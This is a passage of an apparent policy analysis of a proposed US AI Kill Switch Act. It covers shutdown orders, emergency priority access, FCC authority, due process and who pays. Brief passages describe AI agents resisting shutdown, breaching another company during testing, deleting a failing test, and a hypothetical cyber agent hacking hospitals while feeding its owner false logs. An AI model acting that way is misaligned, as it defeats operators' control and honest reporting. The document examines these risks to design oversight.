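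The other deadlines suit investigations better than emergencies. A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident, while a carrier must notify the FCC of a large outage within two hours. DHS would often have to learn of an incident from the victims or the press before it could order anything.

The bill also lacks the two best features of SOP 303, its procedures for verifying an order and for restoring service. An attacker could do enormous damage by emailing a provider a forged shutdown order, so the provider should have to confirm any order by calling a contact agreed in advance. Without a procedure for restoring service, an order could remain in force until DHS withdrew it or a court intervened.

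### The sponsors' case and the critics' replies

Lieu argues that AI systems now take actions as well as answer questions, and that they can behave dangerously or resist attempts to stop them. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said in a statement quoted by Roll Call that no law guarantees that companies can shut down their most powerful models. The lack of such a guarantee is the best argument for the bill, because a company may believe it can stop a model and then discover in an emergency that part of its service keeps running. A tested shutdown procedure is therefore useful even if the government never orders a shutdown.

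In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published in Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue that proposals for AI kill switches are still dangerously unclear about who would use the switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The bill is fairly clear on the first point because it names the official who decides and those he must consult. It also lists what he can turn off, though the list ranges from a single user to an entire model.

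The criticism is right about when a shutdown is justified. A coding agent told to fix a program might delete the test that the program keeps failing. An official could call that a loss of control, because the agent pursued a goal its operator did not intend. Such mistakes do not justify an emergency order, so the definition of loss of control should also require serious harm or a credible risk of it.

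The bill is also unclear about tests. It excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test. The breach arguably still counts, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent that has broken into another company is no longer in one. But the bill does not define "other structured testing". It is also unclear whether the bill would cover the agent at all, because it applies to systems offered to others and part of the agent was an unreleased model. Congress could settle the question about tests by exempting a test only while its effects stay inside the test environment.

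The CyberScoop opinion article *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* calls the switch a backdoor that attackers would try to exploit. It compares the bill with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found a serious flaw. The comparison is weak for a model that runs on its provider's own servers. Anthropic disabled two models in an evening with the controls it already had, and the bill would leave those controls with the company. The objection is stronger for copies on customers' machines, where a provider would have to build in a remote switch that an attacker might find. The article also warns that foreign governments may avoid American models that Washington can switch off, though the June order had already given them that worry without any new law.

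Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, would prefer mandatory monitoring. He said AI systems could not yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist shutdown (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). The Hugging Face breach weakens his claim that they could not autonomously grab computers, but it does not show that OpenAI was unable to stop its agent. Monitoring and shutdown also depend on each other, since an operator needs to notice a problem before stopping it.

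In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. In September the Senate had blocked a similar bill from John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican. If the House bill does not pass by early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in a Congress where Democrats control both chambers and President Trump can still veto it.

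### What a shutdown cannot reach

An order to a provider stops only the copies of a model that the provider controls. If someone has copied the weights to another company's servers, the model can keep running there. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and no order to the developer can recall those copies. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so many more facilities could run a hidden copy than could train the model.

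*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of increasingly drastic responses. The developer or its cloud company can monitor the system, then disconnect it or cancel its passwords. The developer can shut down the model, or the data centre's operator can close the building. After that, the government would have to force network companies to cut the connections or a utility to cut the electricity. Cutting the power may have no effect at first, because on-site backup power can keep data centres running, as it did in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The paper concludes that US officials could not lawfully cut the power fast enough.

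Its main example is a medium-sized company that licenses a powerful model, adapts it for cyber operations and runs it in a rented data centre. The resulting agent breaks into hundreds of organisations, including hospitals, and feeds its owner false logs. The developer of the original model controls neither the adapted model nor the machines, so it cannot stop the agent.

The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help in this case. The medium-sized company operates the agent but is unlikely to earn $500 million from it. DHS could order the developer to act, if it qualified, but the developer would have no way to switch the agent off. A better law would let DHS order whoever controlled the running copy to switch it off, including the data centre's operator, regardless of revenue. Even that law would fail against a copy abroad, or against an agent that could move to new machines faster than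 officials could find it.

### What a shutdown harms

A shutdown order can disable some of the backups that emergency users would rely on in an outage. If the order withdraws a model everywhere, a second host for the same model does not help, so a hospital needs a different model or an earlier version, tested in advance. The bill's option of moving users to an earlier version would help if the provider still had that version ready to run.

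A register of emergency uses would make throttling much safer. If DHS ordered a provider to cut a model to 10 percent of its normal capacity, and registered users normally took 2 percent, the provider could serve them all with a fifth of what remained. Without a register, they would compete with everyone else for the remaining capacity. The provider would have to check that none of the registered accounts was involved in the incident, because an attacker who had compromised a hospital's account, for example, would keep guaranteed access to the model.

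Deciding whether to cut off defenders is harder, because they may use the same model as attackers for similar tasks. Suspending the model slows both, and the attacker may have another model to switch to. The June exemption for trusted partners was sensible, but it came two weeks late. DHS could approve a list of defenders in advance and leave their access on unless the incident concerned them.

### Due process

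The Fifth Amendment normally requires the government to give notice and a hearing before it takes someone's property. In an emergency, the hearing can come afterwards. The Supreme Court held in 1908 that Chicago could seize rotten poultry from a cold-storage company without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue later. The same reasoning could support an order to stop a model during an attack, provided the later hearing was prompt.

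A closer precedent for the June order is *Ralls v. CFIUS*, from 2014. President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government should first have shown the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. The government could reply that nobody has a right to export, but the order also ended Anthropic's sales of both models to Americans.

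Export law makes such arguments hard to bring. It exempts Commerce's decisions from the main statute for challenging federal agencies, so a plaintiff mostly has to show that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. The agency's record matters when courts can review the evidence. In the separate dispute over whether Anthropic is a supply-chain risk, the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the government's record "slim", though a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation.

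The AI Kill Switch Act would offer a clearer way to challenge an order. A company would have 48 hours after the order to ask DHS to reconsider, and DHS would have five days to answer. The model would stay off in the meantime, possibly for a week in total. If DHS did not answer, the petition would fail automatically. The company could also go to the appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

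Only the company has these rights. A customer such as Legion or a hospital could not use the bill's appeal process, even though it might lose more than the provider. DHS also would not have to share its evidence. Congress could require DHS to give the company the unclassified evidence with the order, let registered emergency users join the appeal, and make the order expire after a week unless DHS renewed it with written reasons.

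### Free speech

Closing a mobile network cuts off mobile communication for everyone in the area, whatever they want to say, while an AI shutdown takes away a tool people use to write and find information but leaves them free to speak elsewhere. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are themselves protected speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a case about the chatbot company Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that the chatbot's output was protected. Users could make a separate argument, because the First Amendment also protects a right to receive information.

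The government's best precedent is the Supreme Court's TikTok decision of January 2025, which upheld a law that required the app's Chinese owner to sell it or lose access to the US market. The Court accepted the national security reasons for the law and found that those reasons did not depend on what people said on TikTok. But Congress had debated that law, which gave the company 270 days to sell, so a private letter that takes effect on a Friday evening is harder to defend. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing of encryption code was an unlawful restraint on speech, in part because officials had too much discretion. That ruling is not binding, because the court later withdrew it in order to rehear the case, but the same objection about discretion applies to a licence requirement with no published standard.

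A government can also use a shutdown to punish a company for its views. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Neither fact proves retaliation, and the appeals court rejected that claim in the supply-chain case. A rule that applied the same test to every provider would make suspicions of retaliation easier to check.

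The AI Kill Switch Act's triggers depend on how a system behaves, not on the opinions it expresses, which makes the bill easier to defend. A more worrying clause would require companies to be able to suspend any account that the Homeland Security Secretary identified as posing a risk of breaking the law or the provider's terms of service. After a covered incident, the Secretary could order such suspensions as long as they were proportionate to the incident, with no other limit. Terms of service can be very broad, so an official might find grounds to cut off a journalist or a protest group that had nothing to do with the emergency. Congress could prevent this by limiting suspensions to accounts involved in the incident.

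## Who would be bound, by what authority, and who would pay

The FCC can order a phone company to report an outage because Congress gave it power over phone companies, but no federal agency has similar power over AI providers. Anyone who wants to give AI providers emergency duties therefore has to find a legal basis and decide which companies to cover and who pays.

### Where the FCC's power over carriers comes from

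Mobile carriers need FCC radio licences to transmit, and the FCC can attach conditions to them. Companies also need its authorisation to carry calls to and from the United States. In 2021 it revoked the authorisation of China Telecom's American subsidiary on national security grounds, so the subsidiary had to stop offering those services.

Landline companies answer to the FCC mainly because they are common carriers, which brings them under Title II of the Communications Act. Mandatory Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) also covers other companies' services that connect to theirs. The FCC defines providers to include resellers and subcontractors, so a company cannot avoid the duty just by reselling another carrier's line.

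The FCC has also bound some companies without deciding that they are common carriers. In 2005 it required interconnected VoIP providers to connect 911 calls, relying on its "ancillary" power to make rules that support its specific duties under the Communications Act. A court upheld the rule, and Congress confirmed the requirement in 2008. But in 2010 a federal appeals court threw out an FCC order against the internet provider Comcast because the agency had not tied the order to any of its specific duties under the Act.

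### Does the FCC have power over AI?

The Communications Act defines telecommunications as sending information of the user's choosing "without change in the form or content". An information service, by contrast, lets people generate, store, transform or process information over a network. An AI model that writes a reply generates information.

In January 2025, the federal appeals court in Cincinnati held that even internet access is an information service, which strengthens the case that AI providers are not common carriers. If a company that mainly carries other people's data is not a common carrier, a company that composes answers can hardly be one. The ruling also weakens an argument based on TSP's coverage of connected services, because a data centre reached only through ordinary internet access may not connect to a common-carrier service.

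The FCC cannot enlarge its own powers by writing a broad definition, so the TSP rules' definition of telecommunications services does not give it authority over AI providers. That definition covers sending or receiving "intelligence of any nature" by wire, radio or other means, which would include an AI model's reply. Radio licences are no better a basis. SpaceX, which owns Grok's developer, holds FCC licences for its Starlink satellites, but the FCC would struggle to explain how an outage at a chatbot's data centre relates to the use of radio spectrum.

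The FCC's recent interest in AI has mostly concerned stopping states from regulating it. In September 2025, FCC chairman Brendan Carr said the agency could step in if a state law blocked "modern infrastructure" (Broadband Breakfast, *Trump AI Plan Spurs FCC Review of State Regulations*). The FCC then asked whether state AI laws had that effect. State attorneys general argued in reply that none of their laws was "remotely related to limiting the entry or operation of telecommunications networks" (Duane Morris, *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down*). The privacy group EPIC (2026) argued that Congress had given the FCC no jurisdiction to override these laws.

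That December, President Trump ordered the FCC to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. Carr later said the FCC would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. The advocacy group Public Knowledge maintains in *Can the FCC Preempt State Laws on AI?* that the FCC has never claimed authority over anything relating to AI. The Congressional Research Service, quoted in Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025), had already concluded that the FCC can override state law on a communications service only if it has jurisdiction over that service.

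In 2019 a federal appeals court ruled that the FCC could not broadly bar states from regulating internet access after giving up most of its own authority to regulate it. The FCC therefore cannot easily claim the power to block state AI laws without also claiming the power to regulate AI itself. If courts accepted an FCC disclosure standard for AI, their reasoning might also support a duty to report outages.

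The FCC's strongest case for regulating AI service providers is limited to 911 services. Congress has given it specific responsibilities for 911, and its reliability rules already cover companies that route calls for 911 centres. If a model selected which centre received a call, the FCC could plausibly regulate the company running that model. That authority would not extend to a company whose model summarises a hospital's records.

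### Four other routes

| Route | What it could require | Likely speed | How someone could challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|
| New federal law | Any emergency duty, for any provider Congress names | Years, if an agency must write detailed rules | Free speech; taking property without payment |
| Federal contracts | Priority, backup and outage warnings for users the government buys for | Months | Rival bidders can protest; a provider can refuse to bid |
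| Voluntary commitments | Whatever companies accept | Weeks or months | A company can withdraw, or claim officials coerced it |
| State law | Outage reports; priority for services the state buys | Months to a few years | Conflict with federal law; burden on interstate commerce |

#### A new law, or an old one

Congress could impose on AI providers every duty that carriers have, but it would probably need to let an agency fill in the details, which takes time. CISA's target date for the final rule under CIRCIA, the cyber-incident reporting law, was more than four years after the law passed. Congress could move faster by writing the main thresholds and deadlines into the law, but it would then have to amend the law when they became outdated.

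AI companies also disagree about what Congress should do. OpenAI wants one national standard to replace state laws, according to 高's (2026) report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*. Anthropic supports mandatory testing and opposes overriding state safety laws unless the federal replacement is at least as strong. Google proposes an independent body, with industry support and federal oversight, to verify voluntary safety audits.

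A priority duty should survive a free-speech challenge more easily than a requirement to get a licence before releasing a model, because it governs the order in which a provider answers requests, not what the model may write. Taking capacity without payment would be riskier, because a provider could argue that the government had taken its property. The law should therefore provide compensation.

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act, an existing law, could support outage reports sooner. It lets the President collect information needed to administer the Act. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers of powerful models report on their training, security and safety tests. LawAI found the main public objections to this use legally dubious, but noted that the government had usually used Section 705 for one-off industry surveys, not continuing reports. President Trump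 revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and an outage rule based on Section 705 would be equally easy to revoke. The section will also expire with most of the Act unless Congress renews it.

Section 705 could not authorize the whole scheme. LawAI concludes that comprehensive AI oversight would need new legislation, and Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute.

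#### Federal contracts

DHS could buy priority AI access for emergency users by contract, as it does for landline calls through GETS. The contract could specify a token allowance for registered hospitals, a tested model version and a 30-minute outage warning. No one would first have to decide whether an AI provider is a carrier.

Contracts bind only companies that want the government's business. A contract with one provider would not protect a county that buys its AI from another, unless DHS pays that provider too. The government might also use its buying power to extract unrelated concessions, as Anthropic accused the Pentagon of doing over military uses of Claude. A separate emergency contract, with published standard terms offered to every provider, would reduce that risk.

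#### The June 2026 voluntary framework

The most developed voluntary arrangement comes from *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that Trump signed on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to design a framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified testing process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

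Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies and give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, lists the access period among the notable changes from a rejected May draft. The 30-day limit covers only the time before release to partners, and the order does not limit how much longer the public may have to wait. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

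One provision comes close to an emergency-user scheme. It requires DHS, through CISA, to help state and local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. But it does not guarantee that a hospital's request will go first in a shortage.

The government finished a seven-page framework on July 31, within the deadline, but kept it secret. Officials discussed it with more than ten companies at a White House meeting on August 4. Yicai reported that officials told them the framework would not cover open-weight models for now. The national cyber director and the Treasury and Commerce secretaries shared the lead on the framework.

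Most of what outsiders know about how the framework operates comes from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that on October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. The government's index lists 28 messages telling AI companies which partners could have early access to a covered model. The messages date from June 25 to September 17, so officials were approving partners before the framework was finished and for weeks afterwards. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists. Companies therefore seem to propose customers, whom officials then approve.

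The release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 shows how voluntary participation can work. OpenAI had planned an open launch, but on June 26 it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request. The company said such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). The administration approved a broad release twelve days later.

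The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies cannot safely refuse such requests after the June export controls on Anthropic. The government gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with those controls, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). "De facto licensing" fairly describes the GPT-5.6 launch, since OpenAI waited for approval it had no legal duty to seek. It is less clear whether every covered model now goes through the same process. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the public still does not know which models the framework covers. Conner also wrote the Center's article, so the two are not independent.

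The framework shows that a voluntary scheme can start within two months, but its secrecy makes it a poor model for emergency access. TSP also keeps its users' details confidential, but a hospital can read the published categories, apply and appeal. A hospital that wants to become a trusted partner under the framework cannot find out the criteria. The Center points out that a government could secretly give one political party's committee early access and deny it to the other's.

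A second voluntary agreement followed in September, when Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House commitment to independent audits and stronger internal controls (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Companies can sign a moral commitment more easily than a contract, but a hospital cannot enforce it when the service fails.

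#### State law

States can act faster than Congress. California's SB 53 took effect about three months after the governor signed it. A state could require AI providers to report outages, or require that contracts for its own hospitals and emergency offices include priority service.

A general state duty to reserve capacity would work badly because providers serve many states from the same chips. If ten states each reserved 3 percent of a provider's total capacity for their own emergency users, 30 percent would be reserved. A provider could also argue that one state's rule unfairly burdened customers in other states. Reporting laws avoid this conflict, although providers would still have the nuisance of filing a different form in each state.

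The federal government has several ways to challenge state AI laws. Trump's December 2025 order provides for lawsuits against them and tells the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones, particularly those that make models "alter their truthful outputs" or require unconstitutional disclosures, according to Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026). In July, the Federal Trade Commission also proposed a policy under which a developer could face liability for changing a model's outputs to satisfy state law without clearly disclosing the change, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Proposal Puts AI Developers at Center of State-Federal Regulatory Conflict* (2026).

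Emergency priority does not change a model's answers, so the Trade Commission's proposal should not affect it. An outage law is more open to a claim of forced disclosure, but requiring a company to state how long its service failed is easier to defend than requiring it to repeat an official opinion. The wider dispute over whether federal law should override the states remains unsettled. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still reported competing views in December 2026.

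### Which companies should the duties cover?

A threshold based on the number of users is simple and matches the public's interest in large outages. But a cloud host may know only how many businesses buy a model from it, not how many people use those businesses' products. A user threshold also misses small providers with important customers.

A capability threshold covers models that can do something dangerous, such as break into a well-defended network. This makes sense for safety testing and perhaps for shutdown orders. It is a poor measure of how much people depend on a model, since a powerful model may have no users on its first day while thousands of nurses rely on an older, weaker one. If the test is classified, as under the June framework, a company cannot work out for itself whether the law covers it.

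The third option is to cover any company that serves a registered emergency use. The law would cover very different companies depending on whether it used this test, a threshold of 10 million US users, or a capability test for models.

| Company | 10 million US users | Registered emergency use | Model capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer with its own app | Covered | Covered if an emergency user relies on its service | Covered if its model passes the test |
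| Cloud host that resells the model | Depends on whether its customers' users count | Covered if such a use runs on its chips | Covered only if the law includes hosts |
| Small app built on the model | Not covered | Covered if a hospital registers it | Usually not covered |
| Hosts of an open-weight model | Most are too small | Only hosts with registered users | Could cover every host, or only the developer |
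| Foreign provider | Covered on paper | Can accept duties as a condition of registration | Covered on paper |

A small app company's duty has to match what it controls. A company with ten employees cannot reserve chips in someone else's data centre, but it can tell the hospitals that use its app about an outage and pass their priority codes to the host, as a phone company passes a Telecommunications Service Priority (TSP) code to a subcontractor. The host would then process those hospitals' requests first. If the developer runs the model itself, it would take on the host's duty.

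A user threshold can fail completely for open-weight models. If 2,000 hosts each serve 20,000 people, the model has 40 million users, but no host comes near a threshold of 10 million. A register would cover only the few hosts that serve users such as an ambulance service. The developer loses control of the model once it publishes the weights, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, so it should have no continuing duty to keep the hosts' copies running. A hospital that runs the model on its own computers needs a repair plan rather than a regulated provider.

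Covering the hosts also avoids some legal trouble, because a rule requiring them to serve hospitals first would leave anyone free to publish a model. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, and Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees only a narrow path for federal regulation of open-weight models.

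A foreign company with no American staff or servers could ignore an order from the US government. As a practical remedy, the government could refuse to register a use until the provider signed a contract, named a US representative and showed in a test that the service worked. If an American cloud company hosts the foreign model, the duty can fall on that company instead.

Registered use is the best test of which providers should have priority and emergency warning duties, because it reflects actual dependence on a service. A provider might turn hospitals away to avoid these duties, but paying providers for the extra work would remove much of that incentive.

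### Paying for priority

Carriers recover TSP's costs from the organisations that use it, through tariffs or contracts. DHS reimburses carriers for Wireless Priority Service (WPS). A tariff makes the price public, and the FCC or a state regulator can examine whether that price is reasonable. AI providers can set prices without filing tariffs, so a provider could charge a hospital far more than it costs to provide priority, particularly if the hospital's software works with only one model.

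The cost depends heavily on whether the provider leaves its reserved capacity idle between emergencies. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on inference and reserves 2 percent of its capacity for emergencies. Keeping the reserved chips idle would cost $200 million a year, or $40,000 for each of 5,000 registered organisations. If other customers can use the chips until an emergency, and emergency users need all of them for 100 hours a year, the displaced capacity costs about $2.3 million, or $460 per organisation. Payments for the emergency requests would cover some or all of that $2.3 million. The provider would still have to pay for software, staff, tests and credits to delayed customers.

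DHS should pay the fixed costs, and users should pay the ordinary price for the tokens they use. High fees kept many governors out of WPS, and poor counties are as likely to flood as rich ones. Free registration would encourage organisations to register unimportant uses, but a firm cap on total capacity and regular renewal can control that.

Without a tariff, the contract has to limit the price. The Defense Production Act's rules are a useful precedent because they forbid companies from charging more for a rated order than for a comparable unrated one. An emergency contract could use the provider's published price on the day before the emergency and let DHS audit any setup charges. The provider could spread the remaining costs across its other customers, though competition would limit how much it could raise prices.

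### Wait until AI is essential, or prepare now?

There is a reasonable case for waiting. Americans had relied on telephones for decades before the government began assigning priorities to circuits, and the network it regulated was fairly stable. AI products, including the priority tiers that providers sell, can change within months. Detailed rules might preserve an obsolete design or burden small companies before anyone knows which uses matter. The White House has also argued that government oversight of models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation", according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*.

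That objection is much stronger against approving models before release than against keeping a list of emergency contacts. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI argues that incident reporting and government response capabilities should be "in place before the next major incident". Arnold was speaking about agents that escape their developers' control, but preparing for ordinary outages also takes time, as mobile carriers found when they arranged roaming with one another.

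Waiting for proof that AI is essential also risks getting that proof from a disaster, much as the government created the National Communications System only in response to the Cuban missile crisis. The government can prepare earlier this time without regulating every chatbot. It could start the register and sign a few contracts now, then require reserved capacity only if the register and regular tests show that hospitals or dispatchers can no longer work safely without AI.
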